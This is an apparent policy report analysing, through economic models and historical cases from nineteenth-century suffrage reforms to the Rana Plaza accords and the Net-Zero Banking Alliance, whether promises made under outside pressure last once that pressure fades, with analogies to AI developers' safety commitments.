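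A clear public rule helps because each group knows what the other will regard as a breach. When a government cancels an election, everyone can see it and knows that others have seen it too. Cutting corners in a safety test is much harder to see. A developer's promise to test "adequately" therefore gives outsiders little to coordinate on. They could coordinate more easily around a promise to publish a named test result by a fixed date.

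Government administrators can coordinate, just as voters can. Dragu and Polborn's *The Administrative Foundations of the Rule of Law* (2013) argues that a widely known human rights law can shape what each administrator expects the others to do when ordered to violate someone's rights. Laws can therefore restrain a government through its own staff, and publicising them may increase compliance. A company's published standard might similarly restrain engineers told to release a model that fails it, though they would need to know that their colleagues also regarded the release as a breach.

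*Crisis without Collapse* (Ova, 2026), which seeks to explain why capitalism persists, argues that the way people get their news affects whether they can act together. People in a city square or watching the only broadcast channel see the same thing and know that others have seen it. Personalised feeds remove that shared knowledge, so many people can have the same grievance without knowing that enough others would join them. This is a theoretical result, and feeds can also spread a story to millions of people within hours. But it gives a reason to doubt that widespread worry about AI will by itself deter a company from breaking a promise.

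Joint resistance is only one way to give the powerful a reason to keep a rule. Langtry (2024), in *Why do elites extend property rights*, described an elite that changes its own incentives by admitting new members, without giving up control. The elite can seize other people's resources and share them among its members, or spend them on a public good. Suppose each unit spent on the public good is worth 0.05 to every person. An elite of ten prefers to seize the resources, because each member gets 0.1 of every unit. If it admits ten more people, each member's share falls to 0.05, so seizing the resources is no better than providing the public good. People outside the elite can then invest without fear of losing everything.

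The elite in Langtry's model needs no outside threat to admit people, but it can't take back their property rights afterward, so the model still relies on one irreversible step. For AI, the closest equivalent would be a change that makes safety profitable, such as customers who will buy only from developers with good safety records. A developer would then keep its safeguards for as long as those customers could buy from someone else.

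### What a pledge is worth when leverage is fading

The franchise example can also show how fading leverage affects the value of a promise. The calculation is a new illustration and comes from none of these works. Suppose that outsiders have leverage now, keep it into each following period with probability *s*, and never regain it once they lose it. While they have leverage, the elite pays the highest workable transfers, and each poor person receives 1.8. After that the transfers stop and each receives 1. If *P* is the steady income equivalent to this pledge, then

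*P* = 1 + 0.08/(1 − 0.9*s*).

The 0.08 is the extra 0.8 from one period's transfers, multiplied by 1 − δ to turn it into a steady income. Revolt is still worth 1.5.

| Chance of keeping leverage each period (*s*) | Average number of periods with leverage | Worth of the pledge |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No end | 1.80 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 1.55 |
| About 0.93 | 15 | 1.50 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 1.42 |
| 0.8 | 5 | 1.29 |

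Outsiders should accept the pledge at 0.95 and reject it at 0.9, even though in both cases they are equally strong today and the elite is honoring it in full. The drop from 0.95 to 0.9 halves how long they can expect the elite to keep honoring it.

Ova estimated that opportunities for revolution end about four to nine years after a sharp fall in living standards, because people get used to their new circumstances. If each period in the example is a year, transfers that stop after four years are worth 1.28 and transfers that stop after nine are worth 1.49, both less than the value of revolt. Public anger about AI could fade faster or more slowly, since Ova's figures are about living standards and come from studies of how quickly people's happiness adapts.

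Outsiders also lose by delaying. Suppose they can obtain a permanent arrangement worth 1.8 now, but accept transfers and plan to demand the arrangement later. When *s* is 0.9, waiting one period reduces the value of their position to about 1.73, and waiting five reduces it to about 1.55. The loss from each delay looks small, which may make it easy to postpone again.

The same figures apply to an elected assembly or regulator that the elite can abolish without loss as soon as outsiders lose their leverage, so it too is worth 1.42 when *s* is 0.9. An institution enforced only by the pressure that created it is worth the same as an unlocked pledge, whatever its formal powers. Similarly, a clear rule helps people resist together, but it can't protect them once joint resistance no longer hurts the elite.

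The institution doesn't have to last forever to be worth more than a revolt. Suppose it has some protection of its own, so that after outsiders lose their leverage it has a 90% chance of surviving each period. It then lasts nine more periods on average and is worth 1.60. Even a 73% chance would make it worth slightly more than 1.5.

### Four questions to ask of any commitment

These models suggest four questions about a promise from an AI developer or a government:

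1. **Who can change it?** If the party that made the promise can rewrite it alone, the promise depends on that party's goodwill. A requirement for someone else's consent helps only if that person can afford to refuse.
2. **Who can enforce it?** A right to complain or give advice is not enough. The enforcer has to be able to stop the conduct or make it cost more than it gains, even after the other side has spent money to resist.
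3. **Who would notice a breach?** Somebody needs access to the facts and a standard clear enough for others to agree that a breach has happened.
4. **Does the enforcer's power outlast the original pressure?** A court with secure funding and its own legal authority may keep its power after the public loses interest. A regulator whose budget depends each year on lawmakers' fear of angry voters may not.

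## What the history of voting rights shows

If the franchise-extension model is right, elites should share power when they fear a revolt, and the people who gain the vote should keep it after the fear has passed. European evidence supports the first prediction fairly well. The evidence for the second is much more mixed, because some elites took the vote away or made it meaningless once the new voters could no longer threaten them.

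### Revolutions abroad and reform at home

Fear of revolution is hard to measure because a revolt that an elite prevents leaves little evidence. Aidt and Jensen (2014), in *Workers of the World, Unite!*, used revolutions in other countries as a stand-in. News of an uprising abroad can encourage a government's opponents and alarm its supporters, regardless of what the government itself has been doing. They recorded 42 revolutionary events in Europe between 1820 and 1938 and based their main estimates on the 16 largest. They compared events abroad with the share of men who could vote in 12 Western European countries, controlling for income, schooling, war, lasting differences between countries and changes that affected all the countries in the same two-year period.

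Each additional revolution abroad was associated with a rise of almost two percentage points in the share of men who could vote. The long-run rise was around 30 points, because each gain carried over into later years. Another revolution abroad was also associated with 75% higher odds of a major reform in the same year. A country with a 4% chance of reform in an ordinary year would then have a chance of about 7%, so reform would still be unlikely.

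The effect was stronger in countries closer to the revolution, as one would expect if fear was the cause. The timing of events in 1848 also fits this explanation. Revolution broke out in Paris on 22 February, and Denmark, the Netherlands and Belgium announced concessions between 18 and 29 March. Countries already close to reform may have been more exposed to upheaval abroad, which would exaggerate the effect. But Aidt and Jensen calculated that such unmeasured differences would have to matter at least 2.5 times as much as the differences they measured to explain the whole result.

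They also found that elites were less willing to extend the vote in response to a threat where incomes were more unequal. This fits poorly with the simplest version of the model, in which inequality makes money a worse substitute for the vote. It makes more sense if elites can also use repression, which becomes more attractive when they have more to lose from democracy. Their version of the model includes repression but leaves out payments to the poor. Their results therefore show that threats brought reform, but not that elites extended the vote because nobody would believe a promise of money.

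### The riots before Britain's Reform Act

Between August 1830 and the spring of 1831, English farm labourers burned haystacks and smashed threshing machines in the Swing riots. The general election that followed was in effect a referendum on a bill to extend the vote, which the Whigs supported and most Tories opposed. In *Democratization under the threat of revolution*, Aidt and Franck mapped 2,818 riots and counted those within 10 kilometres of each of England's 244 constituencies. Each additional riot raised the share of a constituency's seats won by Whigs and their Radical allies by 0.47 percentage points, after allowing for earlier Whig support there.

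Riots more than 50 kilometres away had no detectable effect. Places where riots later broke out had not favoured the Whigs in the 1830 election, which took place before most of the violence. Between the two elections, the Whig share of English seats rose from 42.9% to 56.6%. Aidt and Franck attribute about half of that rise to the riots, although the 5.2 points in their calculation are closer to two-fifths of it.

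They used each constituency's travel distance from Sevenoaks, the Kent village where the riots began, to predict how many riots occurred there, and obtained estimates two to five times as large. Saiegh (2024), in *Reassessing the Link between Revolutionary Threats and Democratization*, argued that the gap between the two sets of estimates comes from ignoring non-linear and uneven effects. The smaller estimates are therefore safer to rely on.

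The 1832 act enlarged the electorate from 2–3% of the English population to 4–6%, mainly by admitting men with some property. The labourers whose riots had frightened the elite did not get the vote. Existing voters may have hoped that a limited reform would stop radical leaders from joining forces with the poor. Earl Grey, the Whig prime minister, said he was "reforming to preserve, not to overthrow". By analogy, an AI developer under public pressure might offer a formal role to the critics it finds easiest to work with. This would help the wider public only to the extent that those critics shared the public's concerns.

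### Russia and the paradox of frequent threats

Russia offers a test of the model's paradoxical prediction that people who threaten the elite more often gain less power. Most other theories predict the opposite. Evidence that reforms follow unrest can't show which prediction is right, since an elite might answer any given crisis with votes, money or force. A proper test requires data on how often a group had been dangerous before the elite decided how much power to give it.

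Dower and colleagues had that information for 365 of the districts that received zemstva, the elected assemblies of 1864. They measured the frequency of the threat as the share of years from 1851 to 1863 in which peasants caused a recorded disturbance. In a simple comparison, peasants' share of assembly seats was about one percentage point lower in a fairly restless district, at the 75th percentile for unrest, than in a fairly calm one at the 25th.

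Records of peasant unrest are patchy, however, and random errors make a relationship look weaker than it is. Dower and colleagues therefore used only the variation in unrest that they could trace to the earlier extent of serfdom. On this estimate, peasants would have had 48.3% of the seats in the calm district and 38.5% in the restless one. This larger estimate relies on the assumption that serfdom affected the allocation of seats only through unrest, after allowing for population, soil and distance from Moscow. Using religious divisions to predict unrest gave a similar but less precise result.

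In Solikamskii, a district with a history of large peasant protests, officials gave the landowning gentry more seats than there were nobles qualified to fill them. In a quieter region where eligible nobles were about as scarce, officials let peasants dominate the assemblies.

The evidence supported the prediction but not the reason behind it. If officials withheld seats because they could keep restless peasants quiet with spending, unrest should have brought more spending in districts that had no assembly. Dower and colleagues checked this against the number of rural schools opened between 1860 and 1880 and found that unrest was instead associated with fewer new schools, especially in districts without an assembly.

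One suggested explanation is that officials feared giving rebels access to state institutions. This resembles Paine's argument that sharing power can make an opposition more dangerous. The government may also have wanted local nobles to take responsibility for keeping order. The peasants' seats were not secure, and the government reduced their number when it revised the allocation in 1890.

### Welfare before democracy in Germany

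Germany is Acemoglu and Robinson's main example of an elite that could rely on payments because the threat rarely went away. Otto von Bismarck's government banned socialist organisations in 1878, then introduced insurance against sickness in 1883, accidents in 1884, and old age and disability in 1889. The ban lapsed in 1890, but the insurance was still in place in 1912, when the Social Democrats won more than a third of the vote.

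The socialist threat may explain why the insurance lasted, but workers also paid much of the cost of sickness insurance and helped run the funds, which probably made the insurance harder to withdraw. This possible lock-in makes the German case less clear evidence for the effect of a constant threat.

German workers could vote too. From 1871, men aged 25 and over could elect the national parliament, but the emperor appointed the chancellor and parliament could not dismiss him. Prussia, the largest state, sorted voters for its own parliament into three classes by the tax they paid. Toscani (2013) pointed out in *Why High Human Capital Makes Good Revolutionaries* that one person who paid a third of all the taxes could in theory have chosen a third of the electors. Germany became a parliamentary democracy only amid defeat and revolution in 1918.

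The case therefore fits the model if "the vote" means the power to decide who governs. If it means the number of people who can vote, Germany made its main concession in 1871, when the socialist movement was still small. That reform is hard to explain as a response to a constant threat from organised workers.

### Rival explanations

Elites may have extended the vote because they came to think it right. Liberal ideas and revolutions spread across Europe in the same decades, so their effects are easy to confuse. To separate them, Aidt and Jensen used a list of 371 liberal and radical writers, politicians and other public figures, and counted how many lived in each country each year. The count had no clear link with the size of the electorate, and the estimated effect of revolutions abroad was just as large after accounting for it. But the count is a crude measure of what rulers believed. Changed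 values are also a more natural explanation when the people who gained the vote were not about to revolt, as with votes for women, which Aidt and Jensen left out of their study.

Other explanations start from divisions within the elite. In *Why Did the Elites Extend the Suffrage?*, Alessandro Lizzeri and Nicola Persico (2004) argued that many of Britain's existing voters stood to gain from a larger electorate. When few people can vote, a politician can win by giving favours to those who might switch sides. Favours become expensive as the electorate grows, and a service everyone uses, such as clean water, wins more support for the same money. As industrial cities became overcrowded and disease spread, more of the privileged had reason to want politicians to compete by providing such services. This account explains why some of them supported reform without being frightened into it, and why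 they would not want to reverse it later. It explains less well why reforms came in bursts after revolutions abroad.

Ben Ansell and David Samuels argued in *Inequality and Democratization* (2014) that the main force behind democratization was newly wealthy groups who lacked political power and feared that the government would take their property. Their theory fits the 1832 act, which gave the vote to owners and tenants of valuable property but not to farm labourers. The Whig leaders had also favoured limited reform long before the riots, partly because they expected the new voters to support them.

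Yet the bill survived a House of Commons vote in March 1831 by 302 to 301, and it became law after an election and another wave of unrest. Competition within the elite probably put reform on the agenda, while fear helped the reformers win. Aidt and Jensen allow that the same may have happened in the rest of Europe, with reformers using a revolution abroad to bully their opponents.

All these theories assume that somebody in power chose to reform. Treisman (*Democracy by mistake*, 2020) doubted that this was usual. He reviewed 316 episodes between 1800 and 2015 that met at least one of eight definitions of democratisation, and judged how well each explanation fitted. Depending on the definition, at least one theory of deliberate choice probably applied in 22–39% of cases, while rulers' mistakes probably contributed in 67–85%. King Louis-Philippe of France underestimated his opponents in 1848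 and neither compromised nor cracked down until it was too late. Chile's Augusto Pinochet overestimated his popularity and lost a referendum.

Mistakes explain sudden collapses better than the franchise-extension model does. But the percentages depend on Treisman's judgement of each case, and he studied only cases of democratisation, so they don't measure how often rulers made similar mistakes and stayed in power. A ruler can also misjudge a real threat. Treisman found that unrest was common before democratisation, but that few cases matched the rest of Acemoglu and Robinson's account, in which the poor gain the vote, receive more redistribution and stop protesting.

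Treisman also cites a study in which David Art looked for evidence that fear of revolution drove 16 Western reforms. Art found significant evidence in only two cases and ambiguous support in three more. This only partly conflicts with the statistical work, because threats can raise the odds of reform across a continent even if most individual reforms had other causes.

### France in 1850

The revolution of February 1848 gave the vote to nearly all Frenchmen, raising the electorate from about 250,000 to more than 9 million. In June the army crushed a workers' rising in Paris, and the next year voters elected a conservative assembly. When left-wing candidates won by-elections in the spring of 1850, the conservatives passed a law that required voters to have lived in one place for three years, which they normally had to prove from tax records. About 2.8 million men lost the vote, close to 30%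 of the electorate. Many were workers who moved in search of jobs.

The constitution of 1848 promised universal suffrage. The assembly evaded that promise, without repealing it, by imposing a residence test. Opponents collected hundreds of thousands of petition signatures, but no revolution followed. The threat that had won the vote was gone, and the conservatives acted because the new voters had begun to use their power.

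The president, Louis-Napoléon Bonaparte, restored universal male suffrage when he seized power in December 1851. This let him present himself as the defender of the men the assembly had excluded, who regained the vote because a rival within the elite found them useful. Their votes then decided very little, since he controlled the government and soon became emperor. Aidt and Jensen list the years from 1852 to 1869 as a contraction of the franchise, but not the 1850 law. They therefore date the reversal to when voters lost power, even though the number of people entitled to vote had gone back up.

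### The American South after 1877

After the Civil War, Congress required most of the defeated Southern states to let Black men vote, and in 1870 the Fifteenth Amendment barred states from denying anyone the vote because of race. Federal troops and prosecutors enforced these rules against violent resistance. In 1877 President Rutherford Hayes withdrew the last troops protecting Republican governments in the South.

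Black men lost the vote in stages. Fraud and violence first reduced their influence, though many still voted through the 1880s. From about 1890, Southern states added poll taxes, literacy tests and other rules that avoided mentioning race. In Louisiana, the number of registered Black voters fell from about 130,000 in 1896 to 1,342 in 1904.

In *Suffrage, Schooling, and Sorting in the Post-Bellum U.S. South*, Suresh Naidu (2012) estimated the effects of poll taxes and literacy tests by comparing neighbouring counties across state borders where only one state had adopted the restriction. Each lowered overall turnout by 8–22%. Disenfranchisement also cut the number of teachers per child in Black schools by 10–23%, with no significant effect in white schools. Naidu put the total loss to Black workers at 15% or more of their annual income, while landowners gained. These figures measure the effects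 of the later voting laws, not the withdrawal of troops, but the withdrawal made such laws much safer to pass.

The Fifteenth Amendment remained in the Constitution, but the people able to enforce it stopped doing so. A bill for federal supervision of elections failed in the Senate in 1891, and in 1894 Congress repealed much of the existing enforcement law. In *Giles v. Harris* (1903), the Supreme Court declined to order Alabama to register Black voters, partly because it doubted that a court could enforce such an order against a hostile state. By then the Republican Party, which had once needed Black voters in the South, could win national elections without them.

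### The end of federal preclearance

The Voting Rights Act of 1965 tried to prevent a repetition. Its preclearance procedure required places with a history of discrimination to get approval from the Justice Department or a federal court in Washington before changing any election rule. Voters there no longer had to discover a harmful rule and challenge it after it took effect. Desmond Ang (2019), in *Do 40-Year-Old Facts Still Matter?*, estimated that extending preclearance to more places in 1975 raised turnout there by 4–8 percentage points in the long run.

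In *Shelby County v. Holder* (2013), the Supreme Court struck down the formula that determined which places needed approval, because it relied on decades-old data. Without a formula, preclearance largely stopped. Texas announced within hours that it would enforce a strict voter identification law. North Carolina soon passed a broader set of restrictions, which a federal appeals court threw out in 2016 after finding that legislators had targeted Black voters.

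Researchers disagree about the effect on turnout. *Growing Racial Disparities in Voter Turnout* (Kevin Morris and Coryn Grange, 2024) used nearly a billion voter records from 2008 to 2022 and found that the gap between white and nonwhite turnout grew almost twice as fast in places that had lost preclearance as in similar places elsewhere. But *Voting Rights and the Resilience of Black Turnout* (Kyle Raze, 2022) found that the decision did not widen the gap between Black and white turnout, and *Throwing Away the Umbrella* (Mayya Komisarchik and Ariel White) found no significant fall in Black or Hispanic turnout.

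The studies may disagree partly because they cover different periods, since new rules take time to pass and to have an effect. Campaigners may also have spent extra time and money getting people to the polls, which would keep turnout up and hide part of the harm. And voters in 2013 had protections that Black Southerners lacked in 1900, since they could still vote and could sue under other parts of the Voting Rights Act. Findings of no effect are therefore consistent with preclearance having become unnecessary, but also with other protections having replaced it.

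The decision also shows that a protection can end without losing public support. Congress had renewed preclearance in 2006 by 390 votes to 33 in the House and 98 to 0 in the Senate, but five judges, whom voters could not remove, ended it.

### Why some reforms lasted

Aidt and Jensen list 13 of 22 European countries that restricted voting rights at least once between 1820 and 1938, counting those that fell into dictatorship. Russia widened the vote in 1906, after a revolution the year before, and narrowed it in 1907. When Aidt and Jensen excluded extensions that were followed by a contraction within ten years, the link between reform and revolutions abroad weakened but did not disappear. Reforms made in fear of revolution may therefore have been somewhat less durable than others, though many survived.

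Constitutional protection does not explain which extensions of the vote lasted. The French constitution and the Fifteenth Amendment both stayed in force while legislators worked around them. In Britain, any later Parliament could have repealed the 1832 Reform Act by a simple majority, but none did. Robert Peel had opposed the act, but in 1834 he accepted it as "final and irrevocable" while leading the Tories into an election under the new rules. His party now needed votes from people it had tried to exclude. The French conservatives of 1850 and the Southern Democrats expected to do better without the men they excluded.

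Reform can also make its beneficiaries better organised. Aidt and Leon-Ablan found in *Can Democratic Reforms Promote Political Activism?* that petitioning increased in the parts of England and Wales that gained representation in 1832, partly because civil society groups mobilised more people. Such groups can defend the reform that helped them grow. Black Southerners organised too, but their opponents broke up their organisations with violence, and the federal government stopped protecting them.

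By analogy, this history suggests that an AI safety rule will last longer if powerful people come to depend on it than if it is just hard to repeal. For example, an insurer that prices its policies on audit results would have its own reason to defend the audits.

British workers gained unions, parties and numbers throughout the period, so the elite could never safely ignore them for long. British history therefore can't show what happens to a reform when its beneficiaries are becoming weaker. If Angeles is right that permanent organisation made elites give way, the same organisation may have protected the vote afterwards. The American South, where a constitutional right went largely unenforced for more than half a century, is a closer parallel for people who expect to lose their leverage.

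## What happens to corporate promises when the threat of regulation fades

Companies fear new laws rather than revolution. A company that expects a costly law can offer part of what the law would require and hope that nobody then bothers to pass it. Economists have modelled this bargain since the 1990s, mostly for pollution. Their models fit companies better than the franchise-extension model because the size of a promise depends on how likely a law is and how much it costs to campaign for one.

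### Promising just enough to avoid a law

*Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998) models a negotiation between a regulator and a firm over how much the firm will cut its pollution. If they fail to agree, the legislature may impose a cut.

Suppose a law would require a firm to cut 50 units of pollution, each unit cut is worth 1 to the public, and cutting *z* units costs the firm *z*²/100. Obeying the law would then cost the firm 25. If the law has a 64% chance of passing, its expected cost to the firm is 16, so the firm will voluntarily cut up to 40 units, which also costs 16. The regulator expects a net benefit of 16 from waiting for the law, so it will accept any cut of at least 20 units, which provides the same net benefit. Where they settle between 20 and 40 depends on who bargains better. If the chance of a law falls to 36%, the range drops to 10 to 30 units.

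In a companion paper, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), Segerson and Miceli found that a single firm and a regulator can always reach an agreement that benefits both. If a law is likely enough to pass, the agreement can cut pollution by the amount that is best for society, though it may not. When several firms are involved, each may leave the effort to the others, and they may never reach an agreement with the regulator.

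Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, added the cost of organising. Citizens who want a law have to spend time and money campaigning for it, so firms can head them off by doing just enough to make a campaign not worth the trouble. Lyon and Maxwell (2004), in *Preempting Uncertain Regulatory Threats*, reduced this to a short formula. Let *M* be the cut that a law would require, *V* the cut that the industry makes voluntarily, *k* the cost of a campaign and *r* the chance that a campaign produces a law. Campaigners expect to gain *r*(*M* − *V*), so they stay at home if that is no more than *k*. The smallest voluntary cut that keeps them there is

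*V* = *M* − *k*/*r*.

With *M* at 50, as before, the formula gives these results:

| Chance that a campaign succeeds (*r*) | Voluntary cut if a campaign costs 10 | Voluntary cut if a campaign costs 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 37.5 | 25 |
| 0.4 | 25 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 0 |

Doubling the cost of a campaign reduces the voluntary cut as much as halving its chance of success. The voluntary cut also reaches zero well before a law becomes impossible. When a campaign costs 10, a one-in-five chance of a law brings no voluntary action.

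However, a moderate threat of regulation can produce less self-regulation than a weak one. If a campaign for a law costs only 5 and has an even chance of success, the industry would have to cut 40 units to prevent it. That would cost 16, while risking the law costs 12.5 on average, so the industry does nothing. At a 12.5% chance of success, it would cut 10 units, because that is enough to prevent the campaign. At 90%, it would cut about 44.

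Companies may also promise more when they don't know how strong their critics are. Suppose a campaign has an 80% chance of success and is equally likely to cost 8, 10 or 12. The industry does best to cut 40 units, which is enough to deter even the cheapest campaign. If it knew the cost was 10, it would cut only 37.5. Lyon and Maxwell suggest this is one reason American companies were reducing greenhouse gases in the early 2000s even though the federal government had rejected mandatory limits.

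The model treats a voluntary cut as an investment that the industry can't undo, so it doesn't allow for companies breaking their promises. That assumption fits a filter on a chimney better than a promise to test every new product, which costs money each time. If a company can revise its promise, the same formula suggests that when the chance of a law falls from 0.8 to 0.4, the company can reduce its effort from 37.5 to 25 without giving campaigners a reason to act.

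Maxwell and colleagues tested their version of the theory on toxic chemical releases and found that firms cut them more when the threat of regulation was greater. They measured that threat indirectly, by membership in conservation groups, whose members could also have put pressure on companies as customers or neighbours.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

In 1984 gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the chemical industry fell from 30% to 14%. Its American trade association responded in 1989 with Responsible Care, a set of principles and more than 100 management practices that every member had to adopt. Members set their own targets and assessed their own progress. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist".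 The association had expelled nobody for falling short when King and Lenox studied the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000).

King and Lenox used the toxic emissions data that American plants must report to the government each year. Their data covered 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Of these firms, 130 were in the programme in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each plant with others of similar size in the same industry. Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members.

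Members then reduced their relative emissions more slowly than non-members. When King and Lenox compared each firm with itself over time, to control for lasting differences between firms, the gap was no longer statistically significant. That comparison depends on the few firms that joined or left after 1990, so it has limited statistical power. Neither method gave any evidence that membership sped up improvement. The industry's total toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the decade, but the decline sped up after 1990 only among non-members. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have shifted critics' attention to firms outside it.

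King and Lenox show that a promise can relieve pressure on a company without changing what the company does, even soon after a disaster. They describe a programme of such promises as a possible "smoke screen", because outsiders can no longer tell careful firms from careless ones by what they have signed. Their study does not track what happens as the threat of regulation fades.

The Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, through which American nuclear companies inspect one another, is a contrasting case. It could take its findings to the federal nuclear regulator, and it did so twice. In one case the regulator ordered a plant to shut down. The nuclear industry also had fewer companies, and regulation limited the competition between them, so the regulator's power may not fully explain the difference.

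Responsible Care later became stricter. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that an industry representative responded to King and Lenox's findings by pointing to a new management system and a security programme with outside verification. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King wrote that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaign groups or the threat of regulation, and often on outside checks.

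### Which companies keep their word

In *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, Short and Toffel (2010) studied American industrial plants regulated under the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003, including plants that had committed to find and report their own violations. Plants were more likely to follow through when regulators kept them and their competitors under heavy surveillance, and when the plants had made the commitment without an explicit threat of sanctions. Plants with a poor record of obeying the law were significantly less likely to follow through.

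Surveillance and explicit threats from a regulator have different effects. An inspector who visits often will notice a broken promise, regardless of who made it or why. An explicit threat gets a promise from a company that might not otherwise have made one. Short and Toffel's explanation is that a threat can weaken a manager's sense of having chosen to do the right thing. Alternatively, the plants willing to promise only under threat may have been less committed from the beginning, which would produce the same pattern.

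On either reading, a stronger threat may bring more promises and a larger share of empty ones. This is consistent with Lyon and Maxwell's model, which covers how much companies will do but not whether they do what they say. Still, the risk of more empty promises is a reason not to substitute threats for inspection. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

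Their other study, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, shows how a promise can weaken the surveillance that supports it. On average, plants that committed to police themselves had fewer abnormal toxic releases afterwards, and regulators scrutinised them less. The evidence for both effects came from plants with clean records, so regulators seem to have relaxed mainly where it was safe. They could identify those plants only because they had years of inspection results.

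### Two agreements after Rana Plaza

On 24 April 2013 the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed, killing more than 1,100 people, most of whom made clothes for foreign brands. Under intense pressure, Western companies set up two five-year programmes to inspect and repair their suppliers' factories.

| | Bangladesh Accord | Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Main members | More than 200 brands, mostly European, including H&M and Inditex | Fewer than 30 companies, mostly North American, including Walmart and Gap |
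| Other parties | Two global union federations and several Bangladeshi unions | None from the unions |
| Who ran it | Brands and unions in equal numbers, with a chair from the International Labour Organization | A board of company representatives and outside directors |
| Duties | Independent inspections, published results, and repairs that brands had to make affordable for suppliers | Inspections to similar standards, worker training, a helpline and loans for repairs |
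| Who could act against a brand | The unions, through binding arbitration | The Alliance itself |

Both programmes pressured factories by barring their members from buying from any that refused to make repairs. Each eventually reported that its factories had fixed about nine in ten of the hazards inspectors had first found. These are the programmes' own figures, but they give little reason to think the company-run version did worse at repairs in its first five years, while the world was still paying attention.

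The important difference was that outsiders could take a brand that fell short to arbitration. In 2016 the two union federations brought cases against two brands at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague, arguing that the brands had neither made suppliers repair their factories on time nor helped pay for the work. The tribunal ruled in 2017 that it could hear the cases, and both brands settled. One agreed to pay $2.3 million, most of it for repairs at more than 150 factories. The unions did not need a new wave of public anger to get this money, because they had used the anger of 2013 to secure a contract.

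Both agreements still had end dates. The Alliance closed in December 2018. Some of its members set up a smaller voluntary body, Nirapon, but a court soon restricted its work in Bangladesh. Many of the Accord's brands had already signed a second agreement with the unions. That agreement also met resistance from factory owners and the Bangladeshi government, and in 2020 its inspections passed to a new council of factory owners, brands and unions. The unions kept a separate contract with the brands, including arbitration, by negotiating an International Accord in 2021, which the parties renewed in 2023.

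The enforceable part of the Accord outlived its first term, while the Alliance left a weaker successor. The two groups of companies already differed, though, since European brands were more used to dealing with unions. Each renewal of the Accord also bound only the brands that chose to sign again. A fixed-term contract preserves outsiders' leverage for a few years, but after that they need new leverage.

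### The banks that left the Net-Zero Banking Alliance

The Net-Zero Banking Alliance began in April 2021 under the United Nations Environment Programme, and grew from 43 banks to more than 140. Members promised to bring the emissions from their lending and investment to net zero by 2050 and to set interim targets for 2030. They could leave at any time.

Political pressure in the United States then turned against the promise. Republican officials accused members of boycotting fossil fuel companies and suggested that they were breaking competition law by acting together. Texas restricted public business with financial firms it judged to be boycotting the industry. Donald Trump won the presidential election on 5 November 2024, and Goldman Sachs left the alliance on 6 December. By 7 January 2025 Wells Fargo, Citigroup, Bank of America, Morgan Stanley and JPMorgan Chase had left too, and Canada's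 largest banks followed that month.

In April the remaining members dropped the requirement to align with a 1.5°C limit on warming. HSBC left in July, and Barclays and UBS in August. After a vote of its members, the alliance announced on 3 October 2025 that it would close.

The timing suggests a political cause, since the cost of the targets did not change so suddenly. But fading pressure alone doesn't explain the departures, because the American banks also faced new penalties for staying. The promise was already fragile in 2022, when several American banks threatened to leave over stricter rules on fossil fuels and the umbrella group to which the alliance belonged made those rules optional. Each departure probably also made the next one easier, since the tenth bank to leave attracts less criticism than the first.

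A bank could leave the alliance and keep its own targets, and most of the American banks said when they left that they would keep working towards theirs. Wells Fargo abandoned its 2050 goal within about two months of leaving.

### What carries over to AI

None of these studies examined AI developers, but if their models apply, small retreats are worth watching for. A developer that thinks a law has become less likely has reason to weaken its safety framework gradually, keeping it just strong enough that a campaign isn't worthwhile. It also has more to gain from dropping costs that recur with every model, such as weeks of testing, than from dismantling security systems it has already paid for.

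Competition law may matter too. It gave the banks' opponents grounds to attack them, and King and Lenox note that it often limits how far an industry can punish its own members. AI developers that agreed among themselves to hold back dangerous models could also be accused of violating it, even if their reasons were good.

Other features of the models fit AI less well. In the models, the industry is a single player that would rather have no law. But a developer that spends more on safety than its rivals might welcome a law that made them spend as much, and Lyon and Maxwell accept that companies do not always want to prevent regulation. If such a developer weakened its promises when a law became less likely, it might do so because it had lost hope of binding its rivals, rather than because it no longer feared being bound itself.

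The evidence would also be harder to collect. King and Lenox could test Responsible Care because the law required every large plant, member or not, to report its emissions in pounds. No comparable figure exists for how carefully a developer tests its models. The Accord was also a contract with unions, which had members in the factories and the money and lawyers to bring a case three years after the disaster. Before a similar contract could bind an AI developer, some group would have to take on the unions' role.

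## Who can put pressure on AI developers, and whether that power is shrinking

After Rana Plaza, two union federations could take a clothing brand to arbitration. No single group has that kind of power over AI developers, but several can put pressure on them, each by different means and with different things to lose. The table is this report's own assessment.

| Group | What it can withhold or impose | How quickly | Main cost to itself |
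|---|---|---|---|
| Voters and legislators | Votes, and through them laws, taxes and public inquiries | Months to years | Time and money for campaigns, and lost donations for legislators |
| Courts and those who sue | Damages, orders to change a product, disclosure of internal documents | Usually years | Legal fees and the risk of losing |
| Staff | Skilled work and inside knowledge | Days | Pay, shares and careers |
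| Customers | Revenue | Days for a person, months for a business that relies on one model | A worse product or the trouble of switching |
| Investors | Money for chips and data centres | Days to months | Lost returns |
| Communities that host data centres | Land and permits | Weeks to months | Tax revenue and some jobs |
| Governments | Contracts, chips, permits and access to markets | Days for an order, years for a statute | Slower growth, or a weaker position against rival countries |

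The fastest ways to put pressure on AI developers tend to require the largest sacrifices from the people who use them. An engineer who resigns in protest immediately gives up pay and shares. A voter gives up almost nothing, but may wait two years for an election and then has one vote to cover AI and every other issue.

### Attention that fades and capacity that shrinks

Pressure can weaken because outsiders act less often, as when a scandal leaves the news. The franchise-extension model represents this as a low *q*. Outsiders can still do as much harm as before when they act, so the next scandal restores the pressure. Pressure can also weaken because outsiders have lost some of their power to harm developers. The public may get just as angry, just as often, but its strikes, boycotts and fines do less damage.

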